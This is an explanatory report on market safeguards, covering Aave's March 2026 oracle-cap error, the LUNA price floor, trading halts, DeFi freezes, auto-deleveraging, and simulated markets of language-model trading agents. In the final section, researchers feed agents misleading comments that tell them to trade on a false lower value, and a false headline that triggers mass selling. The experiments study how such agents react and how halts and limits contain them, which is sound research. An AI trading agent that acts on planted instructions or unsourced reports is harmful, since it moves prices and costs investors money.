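| Collateral × threshold | 116.75 | 113.42 |
| Debt | 114.5 | 114.5 |
| Health factor | 1.020 | 0.991 |

Anyone may now liquidate the loan, even though the borrower has done nothing and the market hasn't moved. The same was true of every E-Mode loan against wstETH with a health factor below about 1.029.

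A liquidator who repaid half the debt, 57.25 WETH, would receive 48.4 wstETH. Aave's software would value that at 57.8 ether, but it was really worth 59.5. The liquidator's gain of about 2.3 ether is the borrower's loss. Three quarters of it comes from the wrong price and the rest from the liquidation bonus. The borrower had 8.4 ether of their own money in the position, so a pricing error of under 3% would cost them 27% of it.

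### Two minutes of liquidations

The first liquidations came in the same block as the update. LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations, all within about two minutes, in the two Aave markets that used the faulty cap.

| Time on 10 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:46 | The update takes effect and liquidations begin |
| 11:48 | The liquidations end |
| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused its automatic updates to settings |
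| 14:11 | Chaos Labs says it has found the cause |
| 15:54 | Aave's risk managers restore the correct price |

The bots took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts and repaid roughly $26.6 million of debt. LlamaRisk says it noticed the unusual activity within minutes, which was quick for a human team but too late for those borrowers. Staff cut the limit on new wstETH borrowing to one token while they worked on the repair.

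Aave had no bad debt, and the borrowers bore the whole loss. TokenLogic (2026), in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, puts that loss at 512 ETH, or about $1 million. Liquidators gained about 499 ETH, of which 382 came from the wrong price, and Aave collected the other 13 ETH as a fee on the liquidation bonuses.

Part of the money came back. A bot had spotted the update in the public queue of transactions and placed its liquidations directly behind it. Under the rules of the auction for that place, 90% of the value went to the sender of the update, a computer in Chainlink's network. Chainlink agreed to hand over the resulting 141.6 ETH. BGD Labs, a developer that worked for Aave, recovered another 41.6 ETH by negotiating with a bot operator.

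TokenLogic proposed refunding the borrowers in full, with an extra 1 ETH as a goodwill allowance. After the recoveries, this would cost Aave's treasury about 317 ETH. One forum member supported the refund but wanted the responsible company to bear the cost instead of the treasury, arguing that a contractor that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to test its work.

### How reasonable rules produced a wrong price

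Most of the components did what their designers intended. The cap overrode a rate above the maximum its formula allowed, and the 3% limit prevented a large increase in the reference rate. Using a date at least a week old makes it harder to distort the reference with a brief spike. The liquidators acted on positions with health factors below 1, as usual. According to *Chaos Risk Agents*, the system that carried updates to Aave had passed audits by the security firms Zellic and Hexens.

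The reference rate and its date, however, together record the exchange rate on a particular day. Before the update, the stored rate was low, but its date was also old, so the formula added more than a year of growth and set the cap well above the market. The update raised the rate by 3%, but the new date removed nearly all of that growth. The limit applied only to the change in the stored rate, so nothing limited how far the resulting price could move.

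In one respect, the parts did not all meet their specifications. The 2025 proposal defines the reference rate as the actual exchange rate on the reference date, but no component enforced that definition, and 1.1919 was not the rate on 3 March.

The designers had also focused on prices that were too high. In its comments on the 2025 proposal, LlamaRisk warned that too tight a cap would undervalue collateral, but it described the harm as users being able to borrow less. The same undervaluation would also liquidate a borrower with a health factor of 1.02.

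### The dispute over testing and oversight

Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but described the failure as a narrow edge case. The exchange rate of wstETH normally rises by only 0.06% to 0.08% in a week, so a well-maintained reference would never need a 6.1% correction. The company's tests had not covered a reference more than a year out of date. Its founder also said there had been more than 1,200 earlier sets of updates with no incidents, according to Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave*.

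That record is weak evidence about this update. Outdated references were the reason for automating the cap, and the proposal used wstETH as its example, so the first update was the one most likely to need a large correction.

LlamaRisk argued that the error was predictable because the contract's 3% limit was fixed and public. Chaos Labs could have run the update on a copy of the blockchain, or simply compared the new cap with the current exchange rate. Rekt's *Aave* repeats a report that the software had calculated a similar mismatch a month earlier, before anyone had connected it to the contract. If so, the company had a chance to notice the fault before it harmed borrowers, but the report is second-hand.

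Chaos Labs said afterwards that it would add the comparison, with a margin for expected growth, and choose a reference date that matched whatever rate the limit allowed. These remedies support LlamaRisk's view that the software outside the blockchain was the main source of the error. But the contract could also have rejected the update, since it already had access to both the cap and the exchange rate.

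The two companies disagreed more deeply about who should be able to inspect automated updates. LlamaRisk could see each change on the blockchain but not the private software that produced it. It asked for the right to co-sign changes and to examine the tests privately. It also wanted an independent review of every new system before launch, based on the most extreme update the system's limits would permit.

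The last request is the most convincing, because such a review needs only the public contract. Co-signing would have helped only if the second signer had calculated the resulting price, since someone who checked only that each number was within its limit would have approved the update. A second opinion at the design stage had not been enough. LlamaRisk had itself supported the automation in 2025 and, after private discussions with Chaos Labs, had also supported the *Chaos Risk Agents* system.

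Both companies had something to gain from their versions of events. Chaos Labs needed the failure to look exceptional, while LlamaRisk was arguing for a larger role and later got one. In May 2026, token holders backed LlamaRisk's proposal for a one-year contract worth 3 million GHO (Aave's own dollar stablecoin) and 5,000 AAVE tokens. The stored values are public, so the arithmetic of the failure can be checked without relying on either company.

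Forum members also asked about automatically pausing liquidations whenever the cap pushed a price down unexpectedly. Chaos Labs replied that this could disable the cap when Aave needed it, since the cap has to lower the price if somebody has inflated the exchange rate. The reported rate is above the cap in both cases, but manipulation raises the rate, whereas on 10 March the cap fell while the rate stayed the same. A check when the cap was updated could therefore have caught the error without weakening the cap later.

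### What Aave changed

Aave first corrected the reference rate by hand. *Manual Risk Agents*, a proposal made after the incident, would add a one-day wait before changes to risk settings, during which LlamaRisk could cancel them. Emergency limits on deposits and borrowing would be exempt from the wait. The proposal covered only changes that people prepare, and left automated ones like the March update for a possible later step.

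Chaos Labs left soon afterwards, saying in its April 2026 departure statement that the work no longer reflected how it believed risk should be managed. According to LlamaRisk, Chaos Labs' automatic updates stopped on 8 April. LlamaRisk took over the cap's reference values and began to set them by hand. Each change now needed signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, which develops Aave's software.

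The return to manual control was meant to be temporary. *Aave Risk Framework*, a proposal from June 2026, treats automated risk managers as permanent infrastructure because some dangers develop faster than people can respond. Another June proposal, LlamaRisk's *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE*, would automate the pricing of Pendle's principal tokens again and later extend the system to the cap. Aave's token holders would own the contracts, and the settings behind each calculation would be public. The system would still publish and apply each change in a single transaction, leaving no time to cancel it.

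### The floor under LUNA

A safeguard can also hide a real fall in price. In May 2022 the stablecoin UST lost its link to the dollar, and its sister token LUNA fell from about $80 to less than a cent within days. Chainlink's price feed for LUNA had a preset minimum of about ten cents. Such a floor protects borrowers when a faulty report shows their collateral as almost worthless, but this time the price really was near zero.

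On 12 May the feed stopped at about $0.107 while LUNA traded at around $0.01. Accounts differ on whether the floor stopped it or Chainlink paused it near that level. Venus, a lender on BNB Chain, kept using the old price, so its software valued LUNA at more than ten times its market price.

Two accounts deposited about 230 million LUNA and borrowed roughly $13.5 million. Their collateral was worth $24.6 million at the feed's price but $2.3 million at one cent per LUNA, which left Venus about $11.2 million short. Blizz Finance, a lender on the Avalanche blockchain, suffered the same kind of loss.

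The floor did damage because of how Venus's software used it. When a feed reports its minimum price, the market price could be at or below that minimum, but the software treated it as exact and kept making new loans against LUNA. If it had stopped lending against LUNA once the price reached the minimum, the floor would still have guarded against faulty reports, and those two accounts could not have borrowed the money.

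### How much a safeguard should do alone

The two failures call for opposite precautions. Aave's borrowers needed protection from a sudden fall in the recorded price, while Venus's depositors needed the recorded price to fall quickly. LlamaRisk's proposal for principal tokens limits the size of each downward step but lets the price rise at once. Its simulations used a limit of 0.1%, so a fall of 2.85% would take 29 steps, with a required wait between them. That would give people time to find an error like the one in March, but, like other tight limits on price changes, it would also slow the response to a real fall.

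Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how urgent the change is. Aave's cap had gone more than a year without an update, so waiting another day to check the new values would have done almost no harm. At Venus, however, each hour of waiting allowed more borrowing against nearly worthless tokens. Letting software refuse new loans is also safer than letting it lower a collateral price, because a mistaken refusal inconveniences people only until someone reverses it, while a mistaken price can trigger liquidations that nobody can undo.

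Neither case shows that people would have managed these settings better. The reference rate was so far out of date in March 2026 because nobody had updated it by hand, and people had chosen the LUNA floor in advance. Nobody has published a count of the manipulations that Aave's cap prevented or discouraged, so its benefits can't be weighed against the 512 ETH that borrowers lost.

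## Do trading halts and other circuit breakers stop failures at machine speed?

A trading halt can stop a price collapse if buyers exist and need only a moment to respond. It can also bring the collapse forward if traders expect the halt to lock them in. A five-second halt in the American futures market on 6 May 2010 is the best-known success. The best-known failure came in January 2016, when China's regulator abandoned a new circuit breaker after four trading days.

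Circuit breakers and related emergency rules use four tools. A pause stops everyone from trading. A limit on one participant, such as a kill switch that disables a single program, leaves the others free to act. A limit on the rate of change lets trading continue but restricts the price or size of orders. In auto-deleveraging, the exchange closes winning positions to close losing ones, which changes who bears the loss.

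### Five seconds in May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reproduces much of the official report by the two American market regulators. The company had set its software to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the software would sell 1,800 in the next. If alarmed traders tripled that volume, it would sell 5,400, however far the price had fallen.

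The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone could have filled those offers in under half a minute.

At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard acts when a run of stop-loss orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which was six index points either way for this contract. During the pause, traders could send, change or cancel orders, but no orders were executed. The exchange then held an auction to set a single reopening price. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise, although the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

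The timing suggests that the pause helped, plausibly because the auction gathered the available buyers in one place. In continuous trading, each sale would have gone to whatever buy offer was left. But we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the most active high-speed traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, so the recovery may have come more from new buyers than from any change in the fastest programs.

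The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because the drop had triggered small investors' stop-loss orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price.

The stock market's own circuit breaker was never triggered. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the American stock exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, notes that the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, short of the 10% needed for a halt. The rules of the time also allowed no 10% halt after 2:30 p.m., and the selling began at 2:32.

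### Four days in January 2016

China introduced its circuit breaker after violent price swings in 2015. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January 2016, the rule's first day, the index fell 5% and then reached the 7% limit seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January this took one minute, according to DW, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

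BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that shares had lost 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator says that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effect outweighed its positive one. The rule gave investors a reason to sell quickly, though they may well have had other reasons to sell.

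Analysts blamed trigger levels that were too low and too close together. Once the market reopened 5% down, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before it fell another two percentage points.

American exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997. On 27 October they stopped trading for half an hour after the market fell 4.54%, then closed for the day when the fall reached about 7%, 24 minutes after reopening. Regulators' staff later pointed out that the market had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and that there was little sign of buyers running out when the first halt began. The exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%, then lowered them to 7%, 13% and 20% after the 2010 crash.

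### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason why circuit breakers might worsen a fall in prices. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can reduce their debt by selling when prices fall. If a circuit breaker closes the market, they cannot sell and may be unable to repay. They therefore sell before the price reaches the level that triggers a halt, and their selling pushes the price closer to that level. Economists call this the magnet effect.

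A designer who relies on data from before a circuit breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip, and so will set the trigger too close to the current price.

The model fits China's 7% rule better than the five-second pause of 2010 because trading in the model stays halted for the rest of the day. The model also assumes that the market works perfectly, so a halt has little to fix. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds empirical support for the magnet effect but finds that a circuit breaker can either raise or lower investors' overall welfare.

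Evidence from March 2020 suggests that trading halts helped calm the market. As the coronavirus spread, the American stock market fell 7% on four days, triggering a 15-minute halt each time. The MWCB Working Group found that price swings soon subsided after the halts. Later on those days, the market fell to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, short of the next trigger at 13%. On 11 March it fell 6.07% but turned back before reaching the 7% trigger. The WFE, the global industry body for exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

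Exchanges run these halts, so both bodies were judging their own members' work. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, which left traders hardly any time to rush. Traders had a good chance to see the halt coming only on 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours beforehand.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering a halt based on how violently prices are moving rather than at a fixed price. In its model, this causes less of a magnet effect, because with a fixed price everyone knows exactly where they will be locked in.

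### Why a pause is harder in DeFi

A halt works best when it covers every market where people set the price. Even American exchanges struggle to stop them all at once. CME staff stop stock-index futures by hand after hearing of a halt on a conference call, and in March 2020 this took about a minute each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

DeFi has no such call and no common operator. If Hyperliquid stops trading bitcoin, Binance and dozens of other exchanges continue trading it, and the price keeps falling. Traders on Hyperliquid could not add margin, close a bet or buy at the lower price.

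Pausing a lending protocol creates a further problem, because a loan can get worse while nobody can repay or liquidate it. Suppose the lender pauses everything when ETH is at $1,800 and the earlier borrower, with 10 ETH and a debt of $14,000, has a health factor of 1.03. ETH then falls to $1,300 on other markets. The borrower can't repay, and liquidators can't act when the price reaches $1,750. When the lender reopens, the collateral is worth $13,000. After the 5% liquidation bonus, it covers only $12,381 of the debt, leaving the lender with $1,619 of bad debt that timely liquidation could have avoided.

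### Freezes and grace periods

Lenders have more selective controls for this reason. On Aave, a freeze stops new deposits and new loans of an asset but lets people repay, withdraw and liquidate. A pause blocks every action, including liquidation. Lenders that use Compound's system can disable deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations separately, according to *Guide to protocol risk controls* by Gauntlet, a company that advises lenders on risk.

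In November 2023, after somebody reported a flaw in Aave's software, Aave's emergency Guardian paused the older Ethereum market and froze some assets on other networks. It later paused several of the frozen assets too. The forum thread *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023* (2023) explains that reopening was difficult because borrowers had been unable to repay or add collateral during the pause, so liquidators could close any loan that had become unsafe as soon as the pause ended.

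BGD Labs built a grace period to prevent this. For a set time after the reopening, borrowers can repay or add collateral, but nobody can liquidate loans that involve the chosen asset. Aave's *Liquidations Grace Sentinel activation* (2023) records that token holders' approval took effect on 12 November. For the reopening of the Ethereum market, Aave's risk managers recommended a three-hour grace period for WETH, according to *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023*.

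A grace period protects borrowers but puts the lender at risk. If ether had dropped sharply during those three hours, sound loans would have turned into bad debt while liquidators were unable to act. Borrowers need the grace period most in a volatile market, which is also when it is most dangerous for depositors. A related mechanism stops new borrowing and delays liquidations after an outage on a network built on top of Ethereum, during which borrowers may have been unable to send transactions.

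In April 2026, a freeze came too late to protect WETH depositors on Aave. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) describes how an attacker obtained 116,500 rsETH, a token that represents staked ether, with no deposit behind them. The attacker used much of this as collateral on Aave. Within two hours, the WETH available to withdraw from Aave's main market fell from $689 million to $1.5 million, according to Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*.

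The Guardian froze WETH about seven hours after the pool had run out of it. By then, depositors who couldn't withdraw their WETH were borrowing stablecoins against it instead, and the stablecoin pools emptied too. The freeze could block further borrowing against WETH but couldn't refill the pool. LlamaRisk estimated the bad debt at between $123.7 million and $230.1 million.

Lifting the freeze was also contentious. In a reply to *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, a forum user objected that bots could wait for each repayment and withdraw the money immediately, while ordinary depositors could not. A $100 million loss spread across $1 billion of deposits would cost each depositor 10%, but if half the deposits left first, those who remained would lose 20%. Some restrictions remained after 8 May, when *WETH Unfreeze and LTV Restoration Across Aave V3 Instances* proposed removing them because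 holders had recovered most of the missing backing.

### Stopping one participant, or slowing everyone down

The Ethereum-based network Arbitrum took a narrower measure against the same attacker. On 20 April its Security Council, a group with emergency powers, froze about 30,766 of the attacker's ETH, worth roughly $71 million. Everyone else could keep using the network. Glassnode estimates that the freeze made about a quarter of the loss recoverable.

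A limit on a single program helps only when the source of the trouble can be identified. In May 2010, one program sold $1.9 billion of futures in 13 minutes, and an instruction to stop below a certain price would have removed that selling pressure without closing the market. A liquidation cascade may involve thousands of accounts, each selling a small amount under the same rules, so stopping any one of them would achieve little.

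Speed limits affect everyone, but less severely than a pause does. Hyperliquid, for example, first sells only 20% of a large failing position. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares after the 2010 crash. They later replaced these with price bands, which lead to a short pause if a share's price stays at the edge of its band.

In March 2020, futures prices could fall no more than 5% overnight, and they reached that limit before three of the month's four stock market halts. Each time, the stock market fell 7% almost immediately after opening. The limit had evidently delayed the fall without reducing it, and CME later widened the limit to 7% to match the drop that triggers a stock market halt.

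Limits can also slow a recovery. After most of the March 2020 halts, more shares paused at the upper edge of their price band than at the lower edge, because prices were rebounding.

### How auto-deleveraging works

Chitra (2026), in *Autodeleveraging*, traces auto-deleveraging to the exchange Huobi in 2015. Until then, exchanges had shared out such losses by hand. The following example adapts Chitra's figures to a coin that starts at $100:

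1. A trader puts down $1,000 and bets $10,000 on a rise. The exchange plans to liquidate at $91, and the deposit will be gone at $90, the "bankruptcy price".
2. The price drops to $88 before the exchange can sell. Closing the bet there would lose $1,200, which is $200 more than the trader has.
3. The exchange looks to its backstop or insurance fund to take over the position. If the fund can't, auto-deleveraging begins.
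4. The software ranks the traders who bet on a fall, usually by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage.
5. It closes the losing bet against the top-ranked winner's bet at $90. A winner who had bet $10,000 on a fall from $100 receives a profit of $1,000, although the bet was worth $1,200 at the market price.

The winner has given up exactly the $200 that the loser could not pay. No order reaches the open market, so this step does not push the price down or trigger further liquidations as a forced sale does. But a trader who made the bet to protect coins held elsewhere has lost that protection, and may sell the coins instead.

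The winner can also benefit from having the bet closed. If the price recovers to $95, a bet that stayed open would be worth only $500. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jia and colleagues that found this pattern on Hyperliquid in October 2025. Traders whose bets on a fall were closed by the exchange had exited near the market's lowest prices, though results varied with the timing.

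### What it cost the winners in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Its backstop absorbed much of the forced selling, but the exchange still used auto-deleveraging repeatedly during that time. Chitra counts 34,983 separate closures, affecting 19,337 accounts in 162 markets. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) describes the $2.1 billion as liquidations, so the figure measures the size of the positions, not the money that winning traders lost.

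Chitra estimates that failing accounts were about $100.1 million short. Chitra compares what winning traders had afterwards with what they would have had without auto-deleveraging, and concludes that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more of their profits than it needed. The paper also gives a figure of $653.6 million, which measures the winners' whole accounts, including their deposits. An earlier version also applied the losses to whole accounts, but Chitra switched to profits after public criticism.

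The estimate depends on reconstructing what winners would have earned while prices were changing every second. Some excess is also hard to avoid, because the exchange must decide how much to close before it knows what price the failing positions will fetch. Chitra and colleagues reran the event with other rules and found one that cut the excess to about $3 million. The rerun can't show how traders would have behaved if they had known the rule in advance.

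Hyperliquid had lost nearly half its open interest by 30 November, while Binance had recovered. Several commentators blamed aggressive auto-deleveraging. That is possible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other reasons for traders to leave.

### Solvency, revenue and fairness

Chitra proves that no rule can guarantee solvency, revenue and fairness together in a mathematical model of such an exchange. Solvency means that the exchange can pay everyone, and revenue means that it keeps the customers whose fees it will need later. Fairness requires, among other things, that a trader with a larger profit than another still has the larger profit afterwards, and that splitting an account in two does not change the total loss.

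The conflict arises because the largest profits belong to a few big traders, who also tend to pay the most in fees. To become solvent quickly, an exchange has to take a lot from these traders, and it may lose their business. If it spares them, it must leave the shortfall open for longer or take more from smaller winners. In Chitra's model of repeated price shocks, restoring solvency as fast as possible reduces future revenue the most.

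Chitra also finds that growth does not solve the problem. The total shortfall rises roughly in line with the number of positions, but the largest profit rises much more slowly. If profits follow an exponential distribution, for instance, going from 1,000 positions to a million only about doubles the expected largest profit. The largest profit therefore becomes tiny compared with the shortfall the exchange has to cover.

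This is most worrying for exchanges that take the whole loss from the winners at the top of a queue. The other winners' profits grow too, and if their total keeps pace with the total shortfall, a rule that shares the loss in proportion to profit will take about the same fraction from each winner at any size. Chitra finds that only this "pro-rata" rule meets the fairness conditions. Smaller exchanges such as Drift and Paradex use it, but more than 95% of trading happens on exchanges with a queue.

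### Whose position should the exchange close?

Campbell and colleagues dispute Chitra's description of auto-deleveraging as a way to share losses. They argue that exchanges reduce positions, and that if the closing price is fair, the winner's account is worth the same immediately afterwards. In the worked example, the price was unfair to the winner, who had to buy back at $90 when the market was at $88. Whether anyone loses therefore depends on the gap between the closing price and the market price, and on what the market does next.

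One proposal is to close the most leveraged positions first, and only until the affected accounts have equal leverage. Suppose the exchange must close $60,000 of bets that the price will fall, and three traders each hold $60,000 of these bets.

| Trader | Profit | Account value | Leverage | Closed under the usual queue | Closed under the leverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6,000 | $10,000 | 6 | $60,000 | $22,500 |
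| B | $2,000 | $6,000 | 10 | $0 | $37,500 |
| C | $12,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $0 | $0 |

The usual queue puts A first and closes A's whole position. B keeps a leverage of 10, so a 10% rebound would wipe out B's account and could leave the exchange with a new shortfall. Under the leverage rule, A and B both end up with a leverage of 3.75. The pro-rata rule would divide the loss in proportion to profit. If the shortfall were $4,000, each trader would give up 20% of their profit, and C would pay the most despite posing the least risk.

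For 10 October, Campbell and colleagues calculate that their method would have left Hyperliquid with a lower expected shortfall than its actual closures did. They designed the method to minimise expected shortfall, so this result isn't surprising. They also acknowledge the objection that traders who have just made large profits are unlikely to be the next to fail. The objection is weaker when traders hold several coins, because they may be losing on one while winning on another.

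### Conditions that favour each tool

| Tool | Helps when | Does little good, or harm, when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for everyone | Buyers exist, the pause is short and an auction reopens trading | A longer closure is close behind, or prices keep moving elsewhere |
| Limit on one participant | One identifiable account or program is the source | The trouble comes from many accounts that follow the same rules |
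| Slower rate of change | The price is wrong or the shortage of buyers is brief | The fall is real, or people can sell in a market without the limit |
| Auto-deleveraging | The backstop has run out and further forced sales would lower the price | It closes more than necessary, or leaves the riskiest accounts open |

Rules that traders know beforehand work better than improvised ones. When the price of nickel soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and then cancelled trades that had already been made. Campbell and colleagues note that the decision led to legal challenges and lasting damage to confidence. Crypto exchanges have even less time to decide what to do in a crisis, because their customers are anonymous and can withdraw within minutes. Chitra and colleagues argue that an exchange that left losses to be settled later would risk a run.

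## Do AI agents act alike enough to fail together?

AI agents that run on different language models react to the same information so similarly that adding more of them soon stops averaging out their errors. Whether they fail together depends on what they have read and how they trade. In simulated markets, agents with sound information made prices more accurate, while agents that had all read the same false report caused a crash. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, each with only a few models.

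Liquidation bots act alike because people gave them the same rules and price feeds. AI agents can act alike without sharing code, because companies train their models on overlapping text and towards similar goals.

### How closely different models agree

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market and asked each model how it would trade. The descriptions varied the gap between the price and the asset's estimated value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to every description five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

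A model is supposed to buy when an asset is cheap, so the researchers first removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the asset's price and its value. They then correlated the remainders for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models always departed from what the gap predicted in the same direction and proportion, and 0 would mean that their departures were unrelated.

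The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models. This held for two measures of capability, the MMLU-Pro exam and people's ratings of answers in the Chatbot Arena, neither of which tests trading. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs (p = 0.28 with one measure and 0.39 with the other). Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

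That conclusion goes further than the data. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven took part, only three of the 21 pairs came from a single company, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 models, found about 60% agreement on wrong answers, and attributed it to shared architectures.

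The link with capability is better supported but also uncertain. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if they had the same underlying tendencies. Finally, two models may both have good reasons to respond to a trend or an analyst's view, so agreement isn't necessarily error.

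### Why a hundred agents are little better than five

The correlation matters because it limits how much a large group can average out. Variance measures how widely the remaining parts of the decisions scatter. For N agents with the same variance and the same correlation between each pair, the variance of their average is:

variance of the average = (1 − correlation) × single-model variance ÷ N + correlation × single-model variance

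The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't depend on the number of agents, so it sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues measured a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010. Dividing the floor by the single-model variance gives a correlation of about 0.48.

| Agents | Variance at the measured correlation | Variance if the agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
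| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 5 | 0.0122 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0 |

Five agents remove 80% of the variance that an unlimited number could remove. By the formula used earlier for borrowers' collateral, 100 agents with this correlation provide as much diversification as 2.1 independent ones. Ross and colleagues checked their formula on groups of two to eight models, so the row for 100 is an extrapolation.

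Other measurements of correlation are at least as high. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68.

### The same agreement in two simulated markets

Ross and colleagues then tested how such agents affect prices. Their simulated market had one asset, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI agents traded alongside "noise traders", programs that bought and sold at random. All the AI agents in a run used the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent received recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value.

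With this information, the agents steadily narrowed the average gap between the price and the true value as they replaced noise traders. In markets with only AI agents, the gap was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. These results differed because some models traded more than others when they saw a gap, and Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded the least. The agents' agreement was useful here because they all pushed the price toward the true value.

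In a second test, every agent also received eight comments in each round. In one version the comments were ordinary and mixed, and prices stayed more accurate than with noise traders alone. In the other, all eight comments said that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error then rose with the share of AI agents, reaching five to seven times the level with noise traders alone.

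With the mixed comments, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, as did 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, which was worse than chance.

The misleading comments work much like a wrong oracle price. Any trader that trusted them would make the same mistake, whichever model it ran on, so the result is better evidence about shared information than about similar models. The paper's mathematics implies that mixing models would not remove such an error. The test was also severe, since the comments all agreed and the text included instructions for the agents. Each setting had only three runs.

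Even with ordinary comments, prices became more volatile as the share of AI agents grew, although prices were closer to the true value on average. A leveraged borrower can lose collateral in a brief swing even if the average price is right.

### Four hundred agents and one false headline

Wang and Saxena measured how many agents must agree to cause a crash. They began with the decisions of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and saw each of 108 market situations three times. Half the situations included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

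With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without it, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek usually sold after a sharp fall if the shares had already lost money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock whose underlying value stayed at $100. Each agent made a trading decision every four minutes, at staggered times, using the probabilities measured for one of the models. Other programs, called value traders, bought whenever the price fell below $100. The headline reached about 93% of agents. In a market without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%.

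With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, this happened in 92% of runs. With 300 or more, it happened in every run, whichever model the agents used. With 400 agents, the price fell about 9.6% on average, then recovered within minutes.

The speed of the selling mattered more than its size. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total. In a separate test, a program without AI sold the same number over ten minutes, or 200 shares a second, and the price fell only 2.6%. The value traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price was below $100, so they could absorb those sales at about $2.50 below $100. The agents that received the headline sold about 470 shares a second for four minutes, which the value traders could absorb only at about $5.80 below $100. The rest of the fall probably came from orders that happened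 to arrive together in a market that thinned as prices swung.

The headline acts as a common shock, since every agent would sell even if the others did not. Wang and Saxena also found something closer to a cascade. With no headline, the ten-minute selling program lowered the price by 2.6% without DeepSeek agents and by 6.7% with 400 of them, because falling prices led some agents to sell, and their sales lowered the price further. The agents also deepened a larger outside crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna's agents added nothing to either fall because they did not react to price changes, so a model that worsens one kind of crash may not worsen another.

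### Halts and limits outside the model

The simulation included three controls that didn't rely on the model's judgement. A halt blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. Hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. A source check let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The researchers also tested the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks.

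| Controls with 400 DeepSeek agents | False headline | Ten-minute selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange-style pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

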